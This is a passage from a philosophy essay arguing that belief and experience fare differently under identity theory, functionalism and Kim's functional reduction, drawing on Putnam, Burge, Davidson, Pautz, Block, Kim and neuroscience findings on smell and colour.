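Churchland is in a minority, and most philosophers expect content to have some physical explanation. This is largely why many of them agree with Chalmers that content is a problem while experience is a mystery. They can say what kind of fact would solve the problem of content. Hearts and fuel gauges show how a physical thing can fail to do what it is supposed to do, and an account of error in thought may only need to extend this. Such an account might fully explain the woman's belief that there was a cow, but no account of mechanisms seems to answer Levine's question about why pain hurts.

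This arguably underrates the difficulty, because no solution to the disjunction problem has won general agreement since 1984. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that the whole project had failed. Its author disagrees and thinks Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress. Slow progress alone would not show that content is mysterious, since heat took much longer to explain.

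Kripke's argument gives a better reason for concern. People puzzled by toothache are certain that it hurts, and they want to know how a physical world can contain that fact. Kripke's sceptic questions whether any fact makes it true that someone means plus rather than quus. A dualist cannot supply that fact by adding felt qualities to the world. Even if a headache came with every plus sign, it would not settle what the sign meant. In this respect, content is a harder problem than experience, because giving up physicalism does not solve it.

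The frog raises a similar doubt. Millikan, Papineau and Neander largely agree about its eyes, its diet and its ancestors, but they disagree about whether it makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. This may show a gap between the physical facts and content, much like the gap Levine found between C-fibres and pain. Or the frog's signal may have no precise content, as Karl Bergman argued in 2021, much as no precise number of hairs makes a man bald. Bergman thinks human beliefs are different. If he is right, a physicalist has to identify something that people have and frogs lack, that makes human thoughts definite, and that Kripke's sceptic cannot reinterpret.

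## Why identity with brain states suits experience better than belief

Place's identity theory of the 1950s covered only the experiences that he could not explain as dispositions to behave. Some psychologists had tried to explain even these as dispositions, treating an itch as a temporary propensity to scratch. Place thought that itches needed "some sort of inner process story", whereas belief seemed to need none. If believing that a bridge is unsafe is being inclined to avoid it and to warn other people, neuroscientists need not look for a process that is the belief, just as nobody looks inside a wineglass for a process that is its fragility.

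Smart began from the same division and, according to Polger, inclined towards Ryle's view of belief. Armstrong later persuaded him to extend the identity to beliefs. A glass is fragile because of the way its molecules are bonded, and Armstrong identified its fragility with that state of the glass. In the same way, he identified the belief about the bridge with whatever lasting brain state makes the person take the long way round. Place never agreed, because he thought that the bonding causes the fragility and that a cause is distinct from its effect.

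Even if Armstrong was right about dispositions, his argument shows only that some state of this person's brain is her belief about the bridge, not that the same kind of state is that belief in everyone. A wineglass and a biscuit are both fragile, though their molecules have little in common.

### The same brain, a different belief

According to type identity, believing that water is wet is the same thing as being in some brain state N. Everyone in N would then believe that water is wet, wherever they live and whatever has happened to them. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case that seems to show otherwise, although his own conclusion was about the meanings of words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could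 have told the two apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and an exact counterpart of him lives on Twin Earth. When each says "water is wet", Oscar is talking about H2O and his twin is talking about XYZ, though neither could identify the compound.

Their beliefs seem to differ too. If someone secretly brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and Oscar thought "that's water", he would be wrong. His twin could have a thought he would express in the same words about a glass of XYZ at home, and be right. But if both men wake up with a headache, there seems to be no reason for the headaches to feel different.

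The example is flawed because human bodies are largely water, so Oscar and his twin cannot be exact duplicates. Tyler Burge's 1979 example avoids this problem. A man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then supposes that the same man, with the same body and physical history, had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for a certain ailment of the thigh. He would say the same words to the doctor, and they would be true. Burge concludes that among these people the man would not believe that he has *arthritis* in his thigh, because nobody there has that concept. His brain would be the same, and so, it seems, would the ache.

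1. If believing that one has arthritis in the thigh is brain state N, whoever is in N has that belief.
2. The man is in N in both communities.
3. He has the belief only in his actual community.
4. The belief is therefore not N.

Applying the same argument to the ache means claiming that it would feel different, or not be there, if other people used a word differently, which is very hard to believe.

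Some philosophers reject step 3. They say that the patient has the same belief about his thigh in both communities and is merely wrong, in one of them, about what a word means. Burge replies that people constantly have beliefs involving concepts they only partly understand, and that the patient takes the doctor to have corrected him about his illness, not just about English. I find Burge's reading more natural, but the argument here doesn't depend on it. In the Twin Earth example, beliefs also differ while brain states are the same, and no one misunderstands a word.

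This does not refute physicalism, because the liquid in the lakes and the habits of other speakers are physical too. A physicalist can hold that the man's belief depends on both his brain and his surroundings, and only has to give up the idea that the belief is a kind of brain state.

### Narrow content

Oscar and his twin both expect a clear, drinkable liquid to come out of the tap, and a psychologist would predict the same behaviour from each. Many philosophers therefore distinguish wide content, which depends on the thinker's surroundings, from narrow content, which physical duplicates share. An identity theorist could concede that Oscar's brain alone does not determine the wide content of his belief, and still identify its narrow content with a state of his brain.

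In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz gives an argument that applies to any attempt to identify a belief with a neural state, though he directs it at philosophers who think that conscious thoughts have their content because of how they feel. Suppose that the belief that two plus two equals four, which is presumably the same on Twin Earth, is brain state M. Then anyone whose brain is in state M has that belief. But M could occur in a brain where it was cut off from everything to do with numbers, so that it played no part in counting or in seeing how many things are on a table. It could also occur in a brain where it played the role that the belief that five plus five equals ten plays in ours. Pautz thinks it would be absurd to say that people with these brains believe that two plus two equals four, and that seems right.

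Even narrow content, which doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings, depends on how a belief is connected with her other states, so it favors functionalism over type identity. It may also depend on other people. Pautz points out that on Lewis's and Jackson's accounts, a state's narrow content depends on the role that such states typically play in a whole population.

Could a pain be separated from its brain state in the same way? Identity theorists do not hold that a piece of brain tissue kept alive in a bottle would be in pain. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, reports Block's suggestion that we can find out what an experience requires by asking how much of the brain surgeons could remove without changing the experience. They could remove the eyes, because stimulating the visual cortex directly can produce visual experience. They could probably remove the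 motor areas, since paralysed people still see. Block tentatively suggests that the parts that must stay include feedback loops from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and perhaps connections between the cortex and the upper brainstem that serve as a background to all experience.

An experience therefore needs a setting too, but that setting is inside the head and may be much the same for every experience. A belief needs the right connections to particular other beliefs and things in the world, and these differ for each belief. The contrast is not perfect, though. Some people with brain damage say that a pinprick hurts but that they don't mind it, which suggests that at least the unpleasantness of pain depends on connections with other states.

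### Rationality and token identity

In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson gave a different reason for denying that kinds of belief are kinds of brain state. He argued that people attribute beliefs under a constraint that has no counterpart in physics. Suppose a man picks up an umbrella. He may think it is raining and want to stay dry, think it is sunny and want shade, or have promised to return the umbrella to a friend. We choose the explanation that makes best sense of everything else he says and does, and we revise it if we learn that he believes something that does not fit. If we found him wholly irrational, we could no longer attribute beliefs to him at all. A strict law that whoever is in a certain brain state believes it is raining would let a brain scan settle what he believes, even when the result made nonsense of the rest of his mind. Davidson concluded that there are no such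 laws, and therefore that no kind of belief is a kind of brain state, because an identity would supply the law. He then used the absence of such laws to argue for token identity.

1. Some mental events cause physical events or result from them.
2. When one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. No strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with physical events.
4. The strict law that covers a mental event must therefore apply to it under a physical description.
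5. Every mental event that interacts with physical events is therefore a physical event.

Davidson called the position anomalous monism. It is a monism because there is only one sort of event, and anomalous because no strict laws link the mental to the physical. The man's noticing the rain this morning is some event in his brain, but noticing rain in general is not a kind of brain event.

This also offers physicalists an answer to Twin Earth. Davidson later illustrated the answer with sunburn. Two patches of reddened skin may be alike in every cell, yet only one is a sunburn, because the sun caused it and a lamp caused the other. The sunburn is still a state of the skin. In the same way, Oscar's belief about water may be a state of his brain, even though a state just like it in his twin is a different belief.

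Pain does not seem to be subject to the rational constraint. It can be a reason to do something, but it is not itself reasonable or unreasonable. Nobody reconsiders whether her head aches on the grounds that an ache would be inconsistent with her other sensations. Davidson took intentional vocabulary as the mark of the mental, but noticed that reports of pains and after-images do not obviously have it. His argument therefore leaves open whether pain is a kind of brain state.

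Biologists have few strict laws either, yet nobody infers from this that digestion is not a physical process. Davidson's argument must therefore rest on rationality, not on the lack of strict laws. Critics have also complained that if events cause things only in accordance with physical laws, the fact that the man's state is a belief about rain seems to make no difference to whether he picks up the umbrella. Davidson answered that one event causes another however we describe them, but this did not satisfy many philosophers, who wanted to know whether the man took the umbrella *because* of what he believed.

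Token identity is also hard to apply to belief because Davidson's argument is about events, and a dispositional belief, such as the belief that Paris is in France, is not an event. Such beliefs could instead be identified with Armstrong's lasting brain states, but there may not be a separate state for each belief. A single stored map could underlie all of a person's beliefs about which streets in her town meet, and then no particular part of her brain would be the belief that Mill Lane crosses Station Road. A toothache is much easier for the identity theorist, because it comes and goes at particular times and neuroscientists can look for a brain process that does the same.

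### Putnam's octopus

The best-known argument against type identity, however, is about pain. Putnam published it in 1967, eight years before his Twin Earth paper. He asked what would have to be true if pain were a physical state of the brain.

1. There must be some physical and chemical state such that any creature is in pain if and only if its brain is in that state.
2. It must be a possible state of a mammal's brain, a reptile's brain and an octopus's brain, since Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain.
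3. It must also be a possible state of the brain of any extraterrestrial that could feel pain, and an impossible one for any creature that could not.
4. It is very unlikely that there is such a state.

Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced the same physical state several times, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. He added that identity theorists had to say the same about every psychological state. If people and octopuses can both be hungry, and hunger has a different physical basis in each, the theory is false. This last point is not an objection to someone who identifies only experiences with brain states, unless the hunger in question is the gnawing feeling.

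William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale answered in 1999 that neuroscientists do not work as if Putnam were right. Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of many species when he mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, and later researchers used findings about macaque vision to locate the corresponding areas in people. Neuroscientists also draw the boundaries between brain areas partly by finding out what each area does. These methods would work badly if different species performed the same functions in unrelated ways. Bechtel and Mundale thought that multiple realisation seems obvious only because philosophers describe psychological states coarsely and brain states in fine detail. If a person's hunger and an octopus's hunger count as the same state, a similarly coarse description might make their brain states the same too.

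This explains why the argument looks stronger than it is. But an identity theorist who makes her description of the brain state general enough to cover every hungry creature may end up describing only what the state does, which would make her a functionalist.

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to ask what makes two things different *realisations* of one kind. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realisations, because the metal has no bearing on how they work. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings do work differently, but because they do, there is little to discover about corkscrews in general beyond the fact that they remove corks. Similarly, if the octopus's brain differs from ours only in ways that have nothing to do with pain, pain has one realisation. If the differences do matter to pain, "pain" may be a word like "corkscrew",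 which groups together things that share only a function.

Shapiro's dilemma seems to me to suit belief better than pain. Plausibly, a state is a belief just because it plays a certain causal role in the right surroundings, so beliefs could differ internally as much as corkscrews do. But if an octopus and a person are both in pain, they share more than a causal role, because it hurts them both. We would still want to know what makes it hurt in two such different brains.

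Polger and Shapiro argued in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that two things count as different realisations of a kind only if the features that differ between them are the ones that enable each to do what the kind requires. They found few clear cases of this in brains. In one apparent case, scientists redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see with it, but the rewired area developed an organisation partly like that of the normal visual cortex, and the animals saw less sharply. This suggests that similar abilities need similar structures, and that a worse structure produces a worse ability.

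These replies remove much of the evidence that pain is multiply realised, but they do not answer the claim that it could be. On Kripke's account, identities hold necessarily, so if pain is a process in neurons, nothing without neurons could be in pain. An identity theorist has to accept that consequence or say, as Lewis did, that pain in people is one state and pain in Martians would be another, and that what the two have in common is a causal role. This is one reason why strict identity was, as Polger described it in 2009, a minority view even among physicalists.

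### Felt similarity and neural similarity

Defenders of identity also need positive evidence. By Place's standard, they must show that brain processes explain what people report about their experiences. Nothing in the brain turns green when someone reports a green after-image, but Place did not think this was a problem. He used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that she is describing something literally green inside her. People also report how experiences compare. They say that blue looks more like purple than like green, and brain states can resemble one another in a corresponding pattern even if none of them is coloured.

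Pautz has used such patterns to decide between two views of what gives experience its character. One view is that it comes from the external things our senses detect, so experiences should be alike when those things are alike. The other is that it comes from the brain, so experiences should be alike when the brain's responses are alike. He argues in several papers that the brain's responses are the better guide to which experiences are alike.

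Smell gives the clearest examples. Pautz, in *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, compares three chemicals. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, while R-carvone smells minty. Chemically, though, limonene is no closer to citral than to carvone, and if anything it is closer to carvone. Two forms of carvone that are mirror images of each other also smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway. In 2009 Howard and colleagues scanned people's brains while they smelled limonene, citral, carvone and other substances. In the posterior piriform cortex, the rear part of the brain's main area for smell, the pattern of activity for limonene was closer to the pattern for citral than to the pattern for carvone.

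Colour and hearing provide similar cases. A blue ball looks more like a purple grape than like a green leaf, but the ball's reflectance is no closer to the grape's than to the leaf's. The sounds "da" and "ta" differ in how long the vocal cords take to start vibrating after the speaker releases the air. If a machine gradually lengthens this delay, listeners hear "da" until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, and then suddenly hear "ta". Pautz cites a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues in which gradual changes in a speech sound produced abrupt changes in activity in a part of the temporal lobe.

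Pautz, in *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*, gives loudness and pain as further examples. A sound has to be about ten times more intense physically to seem twice as loud, but its loudness tracks the total activity it causes in the auditory system. Pain intensity has a messy relation to the strength, size and duration of its cause, but he reports that it rises linearly with the firing rates of neurons in the brain areas that respond to pain.

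The recordings are less tidy than this summary suggests. For colour, Pautz relies partly on Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), who analysed how single cells in two macaques responded to 135 colours, 45 at each of three brightness levels, in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*. The recordings came from 300 cells in "globs", small patches that respond strongly to colour, and 181 cells between the patches. The researchers counted two colours as neurally similar if both made the same cells fire at similar rates, and compared these similarities with a standard map that places colours at distances matching how different they look to people. Both groups of cells matched the map, and the glob cells matched it better.

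However, Bohon and colleagues also simulated 300 cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the cortex, and these matched the map to a highly significant degree too, so a match with felt similarity does not show that the matching cells are where the experience occurs. Technicians calculate a colour's place on the map from measurements of the light, using a formula that earlier researchers fitted to human judgements. A philosopher who thinks that colour experience depends on things outside us could say that this formula describes a complicated similarity among the lights themselves. Pautz would reply that nobody would pick out that similarity except by studying human vision, and I think he is right that this makes it a poor explanation of why blue looks like purple.

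The evidence about smell has become more complicated since Pautz wrote. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded from 2,416 neurons in 17 patients who had electrodes implanted before possible epilepsy surgery. The patients smelled 15 odours, eight times each, and chose the right name in about 74 per cent of trials. About 40 per cent of neurons in the piriform cortex changed their firing depending on the odour. These neurons mainly reflected which chemical was present, whereas activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, reflected what the patients perceived. Patients also named more odours correctly in recording sessions where researchers could identify the odour more accurately from hippocampal neurons.

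This seems to conflict with the scanning study of 2009, but an older experiment suggests how both could be right. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, a review from 2023, describes how volunteers sniffed pairs of substances that were alike either in smell (lemony or vegetable-like) or in chemical type (alcohol or aldehyde). The rear part of the piriform cortex responded to the smell and not the chemical type, and the front part did the opposite. The review still calls the question "largely open to debate". The hippocampus also seems a weak candidate for the place where smells are felt. People often smell something vividly and cannot name it, so cells that predict correct naming may have more to do with recognition than with feeling.

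These disputes are about which part of the brain matches felt similarity, and an identity theorist can wait for neuroscientists to settle them. Other objections concern what a match would prove. Pautz admits it is not obvious that any two actual people detect exactly the same property but experience it differently, so he has to infer from the patterns that this could happen. *In Defense of the Armchair* defends naive realism, the view that ordinary perception puts people in direct contact with things and their qualities. It argues that drawing conclusions about the nature of experience from such findings always requires an extra premise that naive realists already reject. They can say, for instance, that the brain determines which of an object's many real qualities a person perceives.

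Even if the evidence shows that experience depends on the brain and not on the things detected, it does not show that experiences are identical with *neural* states. A pattern of similarities is a set of relations, and electronic components could stand in the same relations to one another. A functionalist can therefore accept all these findings. Pautz does not take them to establish type identity either, and presents it as one of several views on which experience depends on what happens inside the head.

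Belief still differs from experience because the important relations between beliefs are logical. The belief that the train is late supports the belief that the next train will be crowded and rules out the belief that every train is on time. To identify a brain state as one of these beliefs, neuroscientists would have to know what it leads a person to infer, and perhaps also how she learned the word "train". Finding that it resembles some other state would not be enough.

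### Whether an experience has to be of anything

The contrast between belief and experience depends on the assumption that an experience need not be about anything. Beliefs are hard to identify with brain states because a brain state does not seem to settle by itself what a belief is about. If experiences also had to be about something, the same difficulty would arise for them.

Pautz argues that many experiences could not feel as they do without presenting certain features. If you see a round tomato against a white background, he thinks, nobody could have an experience exactly like yours that was not an experience as of something round. Now suppose that, by pure chance, a brain with no eyes, ancestors or past comes into existence in an otherwise empty universe and spends five minutes in the same state as yours. If your experience is a brain state, this brain has it too, so something seems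 round to it. But nothing round has ever affected it. Existing physical accounts of content explain how a state can be about roundness by its causes or its biological history, and this brain has no suitable causes or history. Pautz concludes that anyone who identifies experiences with brain states must accept a relation between minds and shapes that is neither physical nor functional. He does not think this refutes the view. A physicalist could hold that the relation depends entirely on the brain state without being identical with anything physical, but she would then have given up part of what made the identity theory attractive.

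In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau avoids the conclusion by rejecting Pautz's starting point. Papineau had argued in *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021) that experiences are intrinsic states of people and represent things only contingently. Pautz himself points out that the printed words "a round thing is present" might have meant that a triangular thing is present, or nothing at all, because only convention connects them with roundness. Papineau thinks experiences are like the printed words in this respect. The experience you have when you see a tomato represents something round because of how such experiences connect with your surroundings. In the solitary brain, it would feel the same but represent nothing.

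Papineau accepts that experience has a rich inner structure, with clusters of features that persist and move together. He finds it useful, with some care, to compare experience to a film playing in the head. But he thinks the figures in the film have "no constitutive connection with the world beyond".

If Papineau is right, what a belief is about is part of what makes it that belief, while what an experience is about is added from outside. Only experience, then, could be identical with a brain state. But this also means that the roundness in your experience of the tomato has no essential connection with the shape. Pautz replies that if the solitary brain could think, it could wonder whether anything really is *that way*, and only something round would make the answer yes. Papineau could say that this thought would not be about roundness unless the thinker had lived among round things. That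 is consistent, but I think most people would accept it more easily for the smell of mint or an itch than for a shape.

### Other animals and machines

The difference between belief and experience affects what we should look for when we ask whether another creature has a mind. If belief depends on a state's role and its connections with the world, it does not matter what the state is made of. An octopus has a nervous system very different from ours, with most of its neurons in its arms, but it could still believe that there is a crab behind a rock if it has a state that tracks the crab and guides its search in the right way. A machine could have beliefs on the same terms, provided that believing does not require consciousness.

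If pain is a kind of brain state, behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. To know whether an octopus feels pain, we would also need to know whether it has the right kind of brain state. As with Levine's aliens, facts about people cannot settle how different from ours a state can be and still belong to that kind. Putnam's confidence that octopuses feel pain rested partly on the assumption that the details of the process do not matter.

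Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) applies this to artificial intelligence. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that produces the pattern. For example, to be fragile is to play the role of breaking when struck, and in a window the realiser is the structure of the glass. Computational functionalists hold that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever mechanism runs them. Block objects that they overlook the possibility that consciousness also requires the biological mechanisms that carry out the computations in animals.

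Block argues that people's criteria for consciousness therefore conflict. If we give most weight to roles, a sophisticated computer system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal, because it does more of what human minds do. If we give most weight to realisers, the simple animal is the better candidate, because its nerve cells work much as ours do. This does not show that machines cannot be conscious. To show that, Block would need to find out which mechanisms matter. But the conflict does follow from the difference between type identity and functionalism. Someone who identifies pain with a biological process in people has no reason to expect it in a machine that merely behaves like a person in pain.

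Interest in the question has spread beyond philosophy. The podcast Mindscape devoted an interview with Block to it in January 2026. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists Block among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is at best a distant prospect. It also reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 per cent expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. These expectations are not evidence about which theory of consciousness is true.

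Chalmers argues against views like the one Block describes by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She still says that the tomato in front of her looks bright red. If experience requires neurons, hers must either vanish suddenly when some particular neuron is replaced, which is implausible, or fade gradually. If it fades, then at some stage she sincerely reports a vivid experience while having only a dim one. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about her own experience. A defender of the biological view can reply that the chips were designed to produce the same reports whatever happened to the experience, so the reports are not evidence about it. This reply is fair, but it is awkward for a theory that began with Place's proposal to explain what people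 report, because a complete explanation of everything the woman says about her experience would leave open whether she is having one.

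## The opposite verdict, that belief reduces and experience does not

Physicalists can explain a mental state without identifying it with a kind of brain state. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Jaegwon Kim argued that such an explanation works for belief, but that no physical explanation works for how experiences feel. He began by asking how anything mental can have effects in a physical world. If beliefs and desires never moved people's limbs, nobody would act. Nobody would know anything either, since a person sees a train only if the train causes her experience, and reasons only if some of her beliefs cause others. Kim concluded that mental states have effects only if they reduce to physical states, and that beliefs meet this condition but felt qualities do not.

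### The exclusion argument

Kim's opponents are nonreductive physicalists, who hold that the physical facts determine all the mental facts but that mental properties are not physical. Many philosophers who accept Putnam's argument about the octopus hold this view. Kim argues that mental properties have no effects if the following four claims are all true.

1. *Causal closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
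2. *Causal exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination, such as the firing squad.
3. *Supervenience.* A person's physical properties determine her mental properties.
4. *Property dualism.* Mental properties are not physical properties and do not reduce to them.

The difficulty comes from combining closure and exclusion. Closure alone does not rule out dualism, because there could be immaterial souls that never affected physical events, and exclusion alone does not favour physical causes over mental ones. Suppose the woman on the platform is annoyed because she believes her train is late. Call the belief M and the annoyance M\*, and the physical properties on which they supervene P and P\*.

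1. Suppose that M causes M\*.
2. By supervenience, M\* must occur whenever P\* does, whatever happened beforehand.
3. M can therefore cause M\* only by causing P\*. In the same way, the only way to relieve a headache is to change the brain state on which it depends.
4. P is also a cause of P\*, since P is enough for M, and M is enough for P\*.
5. By property dualism, M and P are distinct, so P\* has two sufficient causes at the same time.
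6. By exclusion, either M or P is not a cause of P\*. If we reject P, closure requires another physical cause, and we face the same choice again. We must therefore reject M.

On the resulting view, P causes P\*, while M merely accompanies P and M\* accompanies P\*. The annoyance regularly follows the belief, but Kim says the belief does not cause it, just as one shadow of a moving car does not cause the next.

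Kim thought every physicalist should accept closure and supervenience, and he saw no way to successfully challenge exclusion. So a physicalist who believes in mental causes has to give up property dualism. He added that wanting a reduction does not guarantee that there is one.

Exclusion is the most disputed of the four claims. The usual causal argument for physicalism allows an event to have a second cause if that cause supervenes on the first, but Kim's exclusion principle does not. Melnyk gives a counterexample in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book. Drinking five whiskies is enough to make him tipsy, and so is drinking the amount of alcohol they contain. These are different causes, since whisky is not pure alcohol, but they do not overdetermine his tipsiness the way two bullets overdetermine a death. Kim could reply that the whisky works only through its alcohol.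 But a nonreductive physicalist can likewise say that a belief works through the brain state that realises it and is still a cause.

*Qualia and Mental Causation in a Physical World*, by Stoljar, reviews a collection of essays on Kim that raises two further objections. Louise Antony complains that Kim, having written *Mind in a Physical World*, should also have written *Life in a Physical World* and *Mountains in a Physical World*, since the same reasoning threatens the causes that biologists and geologists describe. On Stoljar's reading, Kim would answer that the word "mountain" applies to Kilimanjaro without naming any property it has. Barry Loewer distinguishes two ideas of causation. He thinks exclusion is true if causing something means producing it, for instance by transferring energy, but false if it means that the effect depends on the cause, because the woman would not have been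 annoyed if she had not believed the train was late. Kim held that production is what matters for mental causation and that dependence is often a weaker relation.

I think the whisky example shows that exclusion is less obvious than Kim supposed. But nonreductive physicalists still have to identify a relation between a belief and a brain state that is closer than supervenience and allows both to be causes.

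### Functional reduction

Many philosophers got their idea of reduction from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. On the usual reading of his account, scientists would reduce pain to a brain process by finding a law that people are in pain when, and only when, the process occurs. Davidson and Putnam had argued against laws of this kind. Kim thought finding them would prove little anyway, because an epiphenomenalist can agree that pains and brain processes always occur together. He proposed a different procedure that develops the ideas of Lewis and Armstrong.

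1. Define the mental property by its causal role.
2. Find the state that plays this role in the creatures under study.

The first step concerns what a word means, and the second is for neuroscientists to carry out. Kim (2002), in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, lists a further step, which is to give a theory of how the state performs its role.

If both steps succeed, the woman's being in pain is just her being in that brain state. Her pain then has all the effects of the brain state, and there is no second cause to exclude. The state may differ between species, so scientists can reduce human pain and dog pain separately. According to David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, Kim held that pain in general is only a concept. David compares it with jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Standard functionalists would say that jade is a third kind of thing, which either mineral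 can realise. On Kim's view, there are two minerals and one concept that applies to both.

Kim shows what a functional reduction would achieve with a man called Jones, using C-fibre firing as the brain process.

1. Jones's C-fibres are firing.
2. In human beings, tissue damage makes C-fibres fire, and their firing causes winces and groans.
3. By definition, to be in pain is to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
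4. Therefore Jones is in pain.

The third line explains what "pain" means and adds no new fact about Jones. The first two lines mention only his body and behaviour, so someone who knew only these physical facts and the meaning of the word could work out that he was in pain. The derivation would also explain why pain comes with C-fibre firing rather than some other process, which would close Levine's explanatory gap.

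### Why pain has no such definition

Kim thought the derivation fails because its third line is false. An itch could have the same causes and effects as pain and still be an itch. Philosophers usually present this kind of case with colours, in a thought experiment that goes back to Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a person to whom strawberries and ripe tomatoes look the way grass and cucumbers look to everyone else, and vice versa. She has always called tomatoes red and grass green, and she sorts fruit as other people do. If such a person is possible, her experience of a tomato plays the same role as yours but feels different.

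The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* mentions a difficulty, raised by Harrison in 1967, that whether an inverted spectrum would go unnoticed depends on whether the colours are arranged symmetrically. If people can distinguish more shades between some colours than between others, the way the inverted person sorted samples would reveal the inversion. Kim's textbook chapter *Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem* replies that the inversion only has to be conceivable, because the question is whether a definition by causal role captures what colour words mean. If "seeing red" meant being in a state with a certain role, the inverted spectrum would be as incoherent as a married bachelor.

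In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) considered a functionalist reply to the inversion problem: as a matter of natural law, two people's qualia could not differ unless something in the functional role differed too. They thought it reasonable to wait for evidence on this. But such a law would not help a functionalist who needs a definition, since laws of nature do not settle what words mean. For the same reason, Kim's claim about definition is not refuted by Chalmers's principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences.

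The other answer is that two states with the same role are both pains, however different they feel. That is fairly plausible if everyone's pains feel slightly different. But Block and Fodor point out that, for all anyone knows, a state could have the role of pain and not feel like anything. The functionalist would have to say that a creature in this state was in pain though it felt nothing, which they found "totally unacceptable".

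Block described a detailed case of this kind in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. One man's only task is to press a certain button and change the card to "M" whenever the card reads "G" and light 17 is on. Each of the others has a similarly simple task, and together they give the body the same pattern of inputs, states and outputs that you have. In a second version, the population of China does the men's work by radio for an hour.

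Block doubted that either system would feel anything. He admitted that a brain, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff", does not look like a promising home for feelings either, but we know that we have both brains and feelings. We do not know that the robot has feelings, and its screams are no evidence of pain, because its makers designed it to imitate our screams. One could object that our intuitions about such strange systems are unreliable, and Block agreed that intuition alone does not settle the matter. But a functionalist who wants to define pain has to say that anyone who doubts whether the robot feels pain has misunderstood the word, and that is hard to believe.

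### Whether belief has one

Kim's case for the reduction of belief is much shorter, and Melnyk calls it "rather jejune". As Melnyk reports it, the central claim is that it would be incoherent to deny beliefs and desires to a system that was just like us in its functioning and behaviour. Melnyk thinks other philosophers had already described counterexamples, such as Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. A functionalist can answer that Blockhead is like us only in its behaviour, because it has no inner states that interact as beliefs and desires do.

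We can test Kim's claim by giving the woman on the platform a derivation like Jones's.

1. She is in brain state B.
2. In her, reading "delayed" on the departure board causes B, and B, together with a dislike of cold platforms, causes her to go to the café.
3. By definition, to believe that the train is late is to be in a state with causes and effects of this sort.
4. Therefore she believes that the train is late.

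This derivation does not seem to leave out anything like the hurting of pain. It is also hard to describe an inverted spectrum for belief, in which one woman believes the train is late, another believes it is early, and both beliefs have exactly the same causes and effects. The closest case is probably Kripke's quaddition, but there the sceptic concludes that nobody means anything, not that two speakers have different hidden meanings.

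However, the second line uses mental terms. "Dislike" is one, and so is "reading", since a pigeon can look at the board without reading it. Critics say that a definition of belief that has to use such terms is circular and fails to reduce belief.

Functionalists can remove words such as "dislike" by the method of Lewis's detective story. Block illustrates the method with a small theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows. Someone is then in pain if there are two states such that skin damage causes the first, the first causes the second and makes people say "ouch", the second makes them wrinkle their brows, and the person is in the first. This definition uses neither "pain" nor "worry". A functionalist could define all of a person's beliefs and desires together in the same way.

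The method keeps the words for inputs and outputs, here "skin damage", "ouch" and "wrinkled brow", so these must not be mental words. In 1968 Armstrong distinguished physical behaviour, which is any movement of the body, from "behaviour proper", which implies a connection with a mind. He saw that a definition in terms of behaviour proper would be circular, so he insisted on physical behaviour.

Armstrong's rule is easy enough to follow for pain but much harder for belief, because the movements that a belief causes depend on everything else the person believes and wants. The woman may go to the café, ring a friend or sit down on her suitcase. Block and Fodor note that nearly any behaviour could, in the right circumstances, express nearly any psychological state. These movements are alike in that each makes sense for someone who thinks that the train is late. The causes of the belief are just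 as varied. She may see the board, hear an announcement or notice a porter shaking his head, and these events are alike in that they tell her the train is late. "Makes sense" and "tell" are intentional words. This is the circle that Chisholm and Quine described when they said that nobody can break out of the intentional vocabulary.

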